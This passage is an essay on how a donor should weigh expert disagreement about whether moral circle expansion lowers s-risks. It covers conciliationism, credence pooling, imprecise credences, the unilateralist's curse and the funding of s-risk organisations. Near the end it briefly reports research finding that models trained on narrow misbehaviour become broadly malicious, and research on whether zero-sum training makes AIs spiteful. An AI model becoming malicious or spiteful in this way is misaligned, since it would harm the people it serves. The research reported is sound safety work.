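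This is the equal weight view, a demanding form of conciliationism. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga defends it by asking what would happen if you favoured your own judgement. Suppose you and a friend, who are equally good at judging horse races, judge a long series of them, and you are 70% confident of being right whenever the two of you disagree. After many disagreements, you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, without having learned the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd. For the same reason, a supporter of MCE can't conclude that Vinding is unreliable just by counting the times he has disagreed with her.

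On this view, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given to being right before you thought the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you already had reason to think that a certain friend would be wrong in 80% of your disagreements, you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs. The view therefore does not require you to average your opinion with everyone's.

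This helps with a harder version of the restaurant case, in which your friend says each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. Almost nobody thinks you should take that answer seriously. Christensen explains that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't checked. Elga points out that, before doing the sum, you would have expected that if your friend's answer seemed insane to you, you would be the one who was right.

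Strong confidence is not enough by itself to justify keeping that confidence when someone disagrees. You may be almost certain that a friend's ticket has lost a million-ticket lottery. But if you both add up the numbers on the ticket and she finds that it has won, your confidence should fall sharply, because she is as good at adding as you are.

Few claims about moral circle expansion (MCE) are as easy to dismiss as the $450 answer, which puts one diner's share above the whole restaurant bill. A claim that MCE would prevent more suffering than the future could contain could be dismissed for a similar reason. Vinding warns that people may create more of the beings they value, which is clearly possible, so a donor who regards him as a peer should give the warning weight.

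### Kelly's two answers

Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it irrational to keep your belief. Whether you should change it depends on whether your peer has good reasons that you missed. On this "steadfast" view, the donor should change her confidence only if her advisers show her that she has misjudged something.

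According to Christensen, the same reasoning would let an ordinary diner ignore 17 arithmetic experts who all disagreed with his sum. He also imagines a doctor who has just worked out a dose, then learns that she earlier took a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She should have someone check the dose, even if she later turns out to be in the other 1%. Disagreement can likewise be evidence of a mistake that you can't detect by rechecking your reasoning.

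Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, partly accepts this point. He imagines a mathematician who has found a correct proof that her colleagues all independently judge unsound. She should become less confident, even though she is right. Kelly now thinks that people's reactions to the evidence are themselves evidence, to be added to what you already have, and he calls this the total evidence view.

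Kelly's view still differs from the equal weight view. Suppose the shared evidence makes a claim unlikely, and you correctly give it a credence of 0.2, while a peer misreads the evidence and gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. Kelly thinks you should both settle between 0.2 and 0.5, because the original evidence still counts against the claim.

Agreement causes a similar problem. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, then under the equal weight view they should settle on 0.8. They would then count as reasonable just because they had met someone who made the same kind of mistake. This could easily happen among MCE researchers, who share many sources.

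How much other people's opinions should count therefore depends on how strong the rest of the evidence is. Kelly argues that you can ignore the $450 answer because the total on the bill is overwhelming evidence against it. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions can come to outweigh almost any other evidence, but a large number of opinions adds little if they aren't independent.

There is little evidence about how future people would treat digital minds. That would normally be a reason to rely more on informed opinion, but researchers' opinions on MCE are far from independent. Other parts of the case are much firmer. For example, no adviser's disagreement should make a donor doubt the arithmetic of how far suffering per being must fall to offset a larger population.

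The total evidence view is harder to apply than the equal weight view. It gives more weight to the judgement of whoever has read the evidence correctly, but Anthis and Vinding presumably each think they have. Kelly admits that people can't always tell when they have judged well.

Small differences may not require anyone to change their confidence. Kelly thinks the same evidence can make several slightly different credences reasonable, so the advisers at 0.75 and 0.70 might both be right to keep theirs. That is much less plausible when the gap is large. Christensen imagines being 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while an equally skilled colleague is 65% confident in the only other possible diagnosis. He could hardly order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supported her view just as well as his.

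### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

*More hope for conciliationism* reports that conciliationism has received mostly negative attention since philosophers introduced it. This is awkward for its supporters because, as Weatherson (2013) observes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, anyone who believed the equal weight view would have to become less confident in it, since not everyone believes it.

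*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) describes two philosophers who consider each other equals. Connie is 99% confident in conciliationism, and Steadman is just as confident in a steadfast view. After they talk, Connie follows her own rule and drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she averages the two recommendations and goes back up to about 75%. Conciliationism then looks more likely again, which brings her down to about 62%. If she continues, she settles at about two-thirds.

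Connie's answer is stable, but her method of reaching it is strange, because the more confident she is in conciliationism, the more the method requires her to doubt it.

A deeper objection is that a rule can give contradictory advice if it sometimes requires you to abandon it for a rival, since you can't follow both rules. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that this refutes fully conciliatory views. He recommends compromising on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen finds this exemption hard to justify because people make the same kinds of mistakes when thinking about disagreement as they do in the rest of philosophy.

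Christensen replies that the objection would also rule out principles that almost everyone accepts. Suppose you reach a conclusion on a complex question after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, thought about it long and hard and independently came to the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But a rule requiring this could also require you to doubt the rule itself, if enough clever people rejected it. He suggests that different ideals of rationality can conflict, so a sound rule may sometimes make it impossible to satisfy them all.

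This does not fully remove the tension, and Dixon (2024) still presses the objection in *No hope for conciliationism*. But the objection gives a donor little reason to ignore her advisers, since it is strongest when the disagreement is about how to respond to disagreement. If she thinks the equal weight view and a steadfast view are equally likely to be right, she could average their recommendations of about 0.66 and 0.85 to get about 0.76.

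### When the disagreement is partly moral

Some of the dispute over MCE is about questions of value, such as whether the suffering of a very simple digital mind matters, or whether enough mild pains can outweigh one agony. People can't check a moral adviser's record on these questions the way they can check a weather forecaster's against the weather.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a moral belief is not knowledge if someone rejects it and you have no more reason to suspect that person of error than yourself. If she is right, donors should hold their views about simple digital minds tentatively when people they respect reject those views.

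David Enoch, writing in 2010 about disagreement in general, objected to treating yourself as just one more measuring instrument. He argued that you have to use your own judgement to work out what is true, so if a peer reaches a conclusion that seems false to you, this gives you some reason to think the peer has made a mistake. Christensen had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that the disagreement is also evidence that you have made a mistake. If two equally good watches show different times, yours is no more likely to be right. The comparison works less well for moral questions, because nobody can check whose past moral judgements were correct.

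McGrath and Enoch both write as though moral questions have right answers, but some people think there are no moral facts. Kelly sets aside disagreements where there is no fact of the matter, because he is asking how disagreement should affect factual beliefs. Someone who denies moral facts need not take a peer's different values as a sign that her own are mistaken, but she can still treat the peer's forecasts as evidence.

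For example, suppose Nora does not count very simple digital minds and Omar does. The table shows how confident each is that MCE lowers expected suffering. The credences are invented.

| Beings counted | Nora | Omar | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except very simple minds | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone, including very simple minds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Nora's overall answer is 0.9 and Omar's is 0.4. If they split the difference, they meet at 0.65. But if Nora denies moral facts, she can adopt the midpoint for the beings she counts and fall only to 0.8. If she thinks there is a moral fact about simple minds and gives each side an even chance of being right, she should average 0.8 and 0.5, which again gives 0.65.

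So a donor should ask an adviser how MCE would affect the beings she cares about, as well as whether the adviser thinks it is good. Omar might still change her values by convincing her that she excluded simple minds because she was wrong about what they can feel, or that her reason for excluding them would also exclude some humans.

### Pooling four credences

The plain average of the donor's 0.85 and her advisers' 0.75, 0.70 and 0.35 is 0.66. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The four odds are about 5.67, 3, 2.33 and 0.54. Their product is 21.4, and the fourth root of that is 2.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68.

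*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes multiplying the odds without taking a root. Here that gives odds of 21.4, or a probability of 0.96, which is higher than any of the four people started with.

| Method | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.68 |
| Product of the odds | 0.96 |

It can make sense for a combined credence to be higher than anyone's starting credence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two doctors have credences of 0.97 and 0.96 in the same claim, and multiplying their odds gives about 0.998. Both doctors are very unlikely to have misjudged the situation so badly, so each has a reason to become more confident on hearing from the other. Averaging can't produce this increase, because an average never exceeds the highest credence in the group.

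But multiplication treats every opinion as separate evidence. For opinions about objective chances, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the method as effectively adding the other person's evidence to your own. If you both used the same evidence, you will count it twice. Easwaran and colleagues have in mind people whose evidence probably differs, and offer the method as a useful shortcut that won't suit every case.

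They also show how conversation can create double counting. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 and two other people each have 0.6. Multiplying the three odds gives a credence of 0.90. But if the other two talk first and each rises to 0.69, multiplying your odds by both of theirs gives 0.95, because you have counted each of their opinions twice. MCE researchers who have read each other's drafts may have influenced each other in the same way.

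A rough correction is to replace the number of people with the effective number of independent views. If the average correlation between the four people's errors is 0.6, their views are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Raising the geometric mean of the odds, 2.15, to the power of 1.4 instead of 4 lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.75.

The method also assumes a neutral starting point of 0.5. An adviser who answers 0.5 leaves the result unchanged, and any higher answer counts as evidence for the claim. Suppose instead that anyone familiar with the basic case for MCE would start at 0.7, before looking at any further evidence. Then the adviser who says 0.70 has found nothing new in either direction, the one who says 0.75 has found a little support, and the one who says 0.35 has found strong evidence against the claim. Even if the rest of their evidence is independent, counting the shared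 starting point only once gives 0.63, which is lower than either average.

The figure of 0.96 is therefore misleading here. It depends on treating the three favourable opinions as independent, when they could largely reflect a favourable first impression the whole group shares. A donor who thinks her advisers are partly independent could reasonably end up a little above or below the averages, but nowhere near 0.96.

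### Widening the range instead of moving the middle

The donor could decide that the evidence does not support any single number and keep the whole range from 0.35 to 0.85 instead of averaging. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and usually represent it as a set of probability functions, each representing a complete and precise set of opinions. Christensen mentions this approach as a way to describe the rational response to meagre evidence.

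Copied opinions can move an average but have no effect on the range, while one eccentric can widen the range a great deal. If a fifth person answers 0.20, the average falls from 0.66 to 0.57 and the range extends down to 0.20. If ten more people then repeat a figure of 0.70 that they all read in the same essay, the average returns to 0.66, but the range stays the same.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves considered imprecise credences in a 2016 paper on cluelessness, the problem of not knowing whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad. She distinguished two kinds of case. In the first, you can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. For example, helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver by a few seconds and eventually change which people are born, but you have no reason to expect those changes to be worse than the ones that would follow from not helping. In the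 second, which she calls complex cluelessness, you have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

Moral circle expansion is a case of complex cluelessness. Concern for digital minds could protect them from exploitation, or it could lead people to create many more of them. We can't assume these possibilities cancel out just because nobody knows which matters more.

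In essays published in 2025, DiGiovanni went further, arguing that people are unaware of many of their actions' effects on the far future and understand other effects only very coarsely. They can't list all the outcomes and assign a probability to each, so he thinks they should often suspend judgement about whether an action makes the future better overall. A donor who accepts this might need a range wider than 0.35 to 0.85, since her advisers may all have missed the same possibilities. The argument applies equally to targeted work such as research on AI conflict, which DiGiovanni leaned towards in his earlier guide.

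A critic can reply that a rough guess may still contain information. Suppose a good new study should raise everyone's credence by 0.05. Someone at 0.50 would move to 0.55 and lean towards MCE, while someone with a range of 0.35 to 0.85 would move to 0.40 to 0.90 and still have no overall view. If weak evidence almost never changes a donor's verdict, the donor is in effect ignoring it. The ends of the range can also be as arbitrary as a single number, since it is hard to say why the range should start at 0.35 rather than 0.45.

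The reply is convincing for questions on which people's guesses have a record of beating chance. A donor can reasonably give a single probability that a campaign will change attitudes next year. But nobody has a record of predicting how many digital minds a civilisation will create in a thousand years, so a wide range describes her knowledge of that better. Whether MCE reduces s-risks depends on both kinds of question. She could therefore give precise credences to the early links in the causal chain and ranges to the later ones, which would leave her with a wide range for the whole chain.

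### Applying the rules to the four claims

The table shows what each approach suggests for someone who has read the arguments and knows what the nine researchers concluded. The entries are judgements about the published views, since the researchers did not state credences in the four claims.

| Claim | Equal weight | Steadfast | Total evidence | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign: MCE lowers expected suffering | Modestly above 0.5 | Keep your credence if you judged the arguments well | Modestly above 0.5 | Includes 0.5 |
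| Robustness: the sign survives reasonable changes in assumptions | Below 0.5 | Low, because modest changes can reverse the sign | Low | Low |
| Size: the reduction is large for the effort | Unclear without estimates of amounts | Depends on your own estimate | Very uncertain | Very wide |
| Priority: MCE beats the alternatives | Below 0.5 | Depends on how well you know the alternatives | Below 0.5 | Wide |

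The rules differ mainly in how confident they allow a donor to be in the sign claim. Most of the nine researchers at least lean towards it, but they didn't form their views independently. A donor who is 95% confident in the claim should become less confident under either the equal weight view or the total evidence view. Under the steadfast view she could stay at 95%, but only if the arguments supported that figure in the first place, which is doubtful when so many of them rest on analogy. None of the rules gives her a reason to be confident that MCE increases suffering.

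The rules differ least on robustness. Six of the nine experts doubt that the sign is robust, so giving their views weight lowers confidence that it is. Someone who looked only at the arguments would probably reach the same conclusion, because changing the assumed population growth alone reversed the sign in the simple model. The disagreement is itself some evidence against robustness, since informed people can reach different signs from assumptions that each finds reasonable.

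*What Disagreement about Disagreement?* (Worsnip 2014) describes how moderate versions of conciliationism and the steadfast view converge. They converge in this case because a careful reading of the arguments and a survey of the researchers both count against a robust conclusion about whether moral circle expansion raises or lowers s-risks.

For the size claim, pooling estimates of the amount is more useful than pooling credences. Suppose four people estimate that a grant would change expected suffering by −10, −4, −1 and +6 units. The average is −2.25, a reduction in expected suffering. If the fourth person's estimate were +30, the average would be +3.75, although three of the four would still expect a reduction. Hardly any of the researchers have given such estimates, so a donor who follows the equal weight view has almost nothing to average. A steadfast donor can rely on her own estimate,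 but she should be able to explain how she reached it.

To assess the priority claim, the donor first has to choose what to compare MCE with. The researchers compared it with different things, so she shouldn't average their rankings as if they answered the same question. If she asks whether MCE should come before every other way to reduce s-risks, most researchers who take a position say no or lean that way, so anyone who gives their views weight should have a credence below 0.5. Someone with a steadfast view could still put MCE first, but only if she had studied the alternatives as carefully as MCE.

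## Deciding what to support under the disagreement

Suppose the donor settles on a credence of 0.68 that MCE cuts suffering, which she got by taking the geometric mean of her own odds and her three advisers' odds. She still can't decide whether to fund it, because that figure leaves out how much suffering a success would prevent and how much a backfire would add.

### What a credence leaves out

Suppose a campaign has a 68% chance of cutting suffering by 1 unit and a 32% chance of backfiring and adding 3 units (the amounts of suffering are invented). The expected change is 0.68 × (−1) + 0.32 × 3 = +0.28. The campaign will probably help, but it increases suffering on average, so a donor who wants to reduce suffering should not fund it. If a backfire added only 2 units, the expected change would be −0.04 and she should fund it. The break-even point is just over 2.1 units, and nobody who studies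 moral circle expansion can say whether the real figure is higher or lower.

Now suppose that before paying, she could find out whether the campaign would help or do harm. There is a 68% chance that it would help, in which case she funds it and prevents 1 unit. Otherwise she does nothing. The expected change is −0.68 units, compared with 0 if she keeps her money, so finding out first is worth 0.68 units.

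No real study would be that good. One that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the truth was, would be worth about 0.35 units. At 60% accuracy it would be worth 0.02, and at 58% it would be worth nothing, because she wouldn't fund the campaign even after a favourable result. Another survey showing that people who care about pigs also tend to care about robots might interest psychologists but not affect any funding decisions.

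### What each side would say about the options

General MCE includes most campaigns for farmed and wild animals. Anthis and Paez would fund it, Vinding expects it to help but worries about larger populations, and Lewis doubts that it would do much to change how AI turns out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which makes grants to reduce s-risks, supported such work in August 2020, when it gave $47,409 to the charity Animal Ethics to bring wild-animal suffering into academic research and mainstream animal advocacy. The fund's managers tentatively believed that careful work of this kind could change people's moral outlook for a long time. They also feared that uncooperative activists might do accidental harm, for instance by calling for the destruction of rainforests. They planned to check whether such work was robustly valuable before considering another grant to the group. Their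 published list shows no further grants to Animal Ethics, although in 2022 they funded academic research on long-term wild-animal suffering.

Vinding would pair MCE with work to deepen concern for suffering. In the earlier model, if MCE halves the suffering per being but doubles the population, total suffering stays the same. If deeper concern for suffering also limited population growth to 20%, the total would fall by 40%.

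A classical utilitarian who would gladly fund MCE might refuse to fund the second half, which discourages creating happy minds if some miserable ones would be created too. DiGiovanni suggests promoting reflection in ways that open-minded people would welcome whatever conclusions they reached, such as presenting arguments and thought experiments that philosophers have neglected. He also suggests arguing against pure retribution, the idea that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself. Many people who reject suffering-focused ethics could accept that argument. It is also relevant to deliberate cruelty, the harm that a wider moral circle protects against least.

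Advocacy for digital minds does not depend on concern for hens spreading to software. The public may be fairly receptive to it. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Sentience Institute's nationally representative survey found surprisingly high moral concern for AI welfare in 2021, and significantly more in 2023.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. According to Heather Alexander, writing in the same magazine, several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI and to reject the possibility of AI consciousness. Both Hendrycks, who fears for humans, and Vinding, who fears for the minds that would suffer, have reason to distrust a campaign that celebrates digital happiness. They would have less reason to object to a campaign that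 asked companies not to build minds capable of agony.

Outreach to AI developers involves far fewer people and could work faster. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, many promising technical measures against s-risks have to go through AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes. Lewis's doubt about designers' moral circles applies less here, because advocates can ask for specific safeguards instead of trying to change designers' values. DiGiovanni mentions stronger security and internal checks to keep malevolent people from gaining control of a powerful system, and coordination between companies to keep separately trained AIs from having incompatible bargaining standards. He also explains that companies may ignore such requests because, in a race, they have little incentive to adopt measures that guard against rare disasters but don't improve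 the product.

Work on cooperation between AI systems is useful even if nobody's moral circle changes. An MCE supporter can reply that two AIs might bargain perfectly, divide a galaxy and each fill its half with suffering workers. Peace would not help those workers unless at least one of the AIs cared about them. If one did, good bargaining would let it trade for their protection, so cooperation work and MCE could each make the other more valuable.

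Research and capacity building are productive ways to postpone choosing between these options. In its *Strategic plan*, the Center for Reducing Suffering compares its approach to patient philanthropy, which usually means investing money to spend later. The center wants future people who try to reduce suffering to have better ideas, contacts and social norms than their predecessors. DiGiovanni notes that those people will know more than we do but have less time to prepare. Capacity can also be lost, as when the Center on Long-Term Risk cut back its community building in 2025 after several staff members left.

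Holding the money until researchers know more cannot cause any of the backfires. But if values have a 5% chance of locking in each year, they have only a 60% chance of still being open to change in ten years. A perfect answer about the sign would therefore be worth 0.41 units in ten years, compared with 0.68 now. Also, if every donor waits, nobody will fund the research they are waiting for.

The table shows how far each option escapes four objections to MCE, and one problem that remains.

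| Option | More beings | Near misses and threats | Concern may not spread | Early lock-in | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General MCE | No | No | No | No | Backlash |
| MCE with deeper concern for suffering | Mostly | No | No | No | Fewer people share both aims |
| Advocacy for digital minds | No | No | Yes | Partly | Opposition from people who fear for humans |
| Outreach to AI developers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Competitive pressure on companies |
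| Cooperation between AI systems | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No help for minds that no AI cares about |
| Research and capacity building | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Someone still has to act on the results |
| Waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody learns unless others pay |

The lower rows look better partly because the four objections are about MCE, and critics have spent less time looking for ways the alternatives could go wrong.

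### When one group can act for everyone

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each act without the others' agreement, the person who most overestimates the benefits is most likely to act. If each of *N* groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five groups and a 0.2 chance each, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

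If the five groups agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance would fall to about 6%, again assuming independent errors. If all five had taken the same mistake from the same essay, the chance would be 20% with or without a vote. Groups that work on MCE probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

A group that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by imagining that it is the most optimistic of those able to act, and asking whether it would still go ahead. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but when there are four, each should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often treat the curse as affecting all decision-makers, however rational.

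In public advocacy, the unilateralist's curse matters very little for a twentieth charity campaigning for hens. The charity's effect adds to that of the other nineteen, so misjudging the benefits changes the total only slightly. The curse applies when a single group can produce most of the effect and others would struggle to undo it. For example, one organisation could tie digital minds to a political party before anyone else had introduced the subject to the public, or persuade a leading AI company to write the interests of every sentient being into a system's final goal. A group considering either step should first consult others, including people who decided against working on digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea.

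Other groups' inaction is weak evidence that a project is harmful, unless they considered the project and rejected it for that reason. When the Sentience Institute decided in 2018 not to focus on digital minds, its main worry was a lack of support, so it would have been a mistake to treat that decision as evidence that advocacy for digital minds was harmful.

The most serious objection is that moral progress has often depended on people who would have lost the vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought this would do harm. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg.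 Widening the electorate works less well for digital minds, since the beings with most at stake can't vote. It seems reasonable to consult widely before taking a step that would be hard to reverse, and to run small, reversible projects without asking permission.

### Other people's values and a mixed portfolio

DiGiovanni imagines one person who lobbies governments against space exploration because they want to prevent suffering, and another who lobbies in favour because they want to build a great civilisation. Their efforts may cancel out. If each had $1 million, they could instead spend the combined $2 million on working out how to settle space without creating miserable minds, which would give both of them something they want.

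Such deals are possible because most moral views count severe suffering as bad, even though they differ on what is good. This favours projects with a narrow aim. A Christian, a classical utilitarian and an antinatalist could all support a rule against training software with intense pain, but they would not agree on how many digital minds should exist. A post on the Center for Reducing Suffering's blog argues that advocates should avoid identifying with any political tribe, because a culture war invites backlash and shrinks the coalition of people willing to help.

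Despite the disagreement, a donor with $1,000 who wants only to minimise expected suffering usually does better to give it all to the best option than to spread it around, because money moved to the second best achieves less. A foundation can do better by splitting its money, since its grants are large enough to use up the best opportunities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first $100,000 spent on AI cooperation prevents 10 units of suffering, the second 6 and the third 3, while the first $100,000 spent on advocacy for digital minds prevents 5. With $300,000, the foundation would prevent 19 units by funding only AI cooperation and 21 by giving the last $100,000 to advocacy.

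One option can also make another safer. For example, research on surrogate goals could reduce the risk of advocacy for digital minds if the worry about threats proves correct.

For someone whose main concern is s-risks, the evidence favours spending most on work that would still be useful if MCE backfired: cooperation between AI systems, safeguards at AI companies, and research on the cruxes. A smaller share could go to advocacy for digital minds that stresses preventing suffering. Campaigns for farmed animals are hard to justify on s-risk grounds alone, but a donor may still rank them first if they also value the benefits to animals alive today, or if they find Anthis's forecasts of exploitation much more convincing than Vinding's fear of larger populations.

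### What the organisations prioritised in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk has one research agenda on how traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge in language models, and another on developing safe Pareto improvements. Neither is about moral circles. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its researchers contributed to the finding that models trained on narrow misbehaviour can become malicious more generally. They also investigated whether training an AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. The center was drafting policies to propose to AI companies and sought $400,000 for 2026. It admits that promoting safe Pareto improvements might sometimes undermine them, and part of its research is on when its own work could backfire.

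By November 2026, four researchers had joined the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026), whose main interest is agential s-risks. One is James Faville, who wrote the *Hidden complexity* essay and now works partly on AI conflict.

The Center for Reducing Suffering comes closest to practising Vinding's pairing, since it promotes both suffering-focused ethics and moral concern for all sentient beings. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked for $200,000, partly to run a fellowship and continue research on s-risks and ethics. A year later it was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* describes one task for such researchers, which is to check whether policies designed to protect national security or prevent extinction would also reduce suffering.

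The Sentience Institute has changed its focus the most since 2018. Pauketat writes that it now focuses on digital minds, although it still surveys attitudes to animals and food technology. Its current projects include a study of whether people's interactions with robots in Japan have spillover effects.

Funders have moved in the same direction. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the Digital Sentience Consortium, in which Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund support research on AI consciousness and moral status, and projects on law and public communication. Longview opened another funding round in 2026 and was particularly interested in legal frameworks, AI introspection and trade between AI agents, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope’s Encyclical on AI* (2026). Macroscopic Ventures also funds the Center on Long-Term Risk, so at least one funder already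 supports both digital minds work and research on AI conflict.

Larger research organisations cover some of the same ground. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) puts Rethink Priorities' core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, spread across global health, animal welfare, surveys, and research that includes digital minds. Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly to start work on digital rights and space governance.

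These budgets weaken Anthis's 2018 argument that MCE was neglected, which he made when he knew of only one effective altruist organisation explicitly committed to it. Concern for digital minds now has dedicated funders. Groups that work specifically on s-risks are still much smaller, so an extra $100,000 would probably change more at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has about three full-time staff, than at Rethink Priorities.

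### Mistakes to watch for

A donor can act despite the experts' disagreement, which is mainly about MCE's robustness and priority. Funding security at AI companies, for example, doesn't require settling either question. Someone who finds deep uncertainty about the far future paralysing still has reasons to help hens or people alive today, and can choose among such projects by their near-term effects.

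A donor should also give little weight to the number of organisations behind the shift towards AI, because they share people and money. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and helps decide the Center on Long-Term Risk's grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund paid $83,343 towards DiGiovanni's graduate studies.

The third mistake is to give a vivid backfire story more weight than its probability warrants. An AI that torments every being its designers loved is more memorable than a population that grows a little too fast. Suppose the first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening because of a campaign and would add 1,000 units of suffering, while the second has a 1 in 5 chance and would add 1 unit. The first adds 0.01 units in expectation and the second adds 0.2, so the second matters 20 times as much. But if the first would add a million units, it would matter 50 times as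 much as the second, so a donor can't dismiss it just for sounding like science fiction. The same goes for vivid stories in favour of MCE, such as galaxies full of digital factory farms. Before comparing stories, a donor can take a few minutes to write down a probability and a size for each, then ask an adviser about any number they can't defend.
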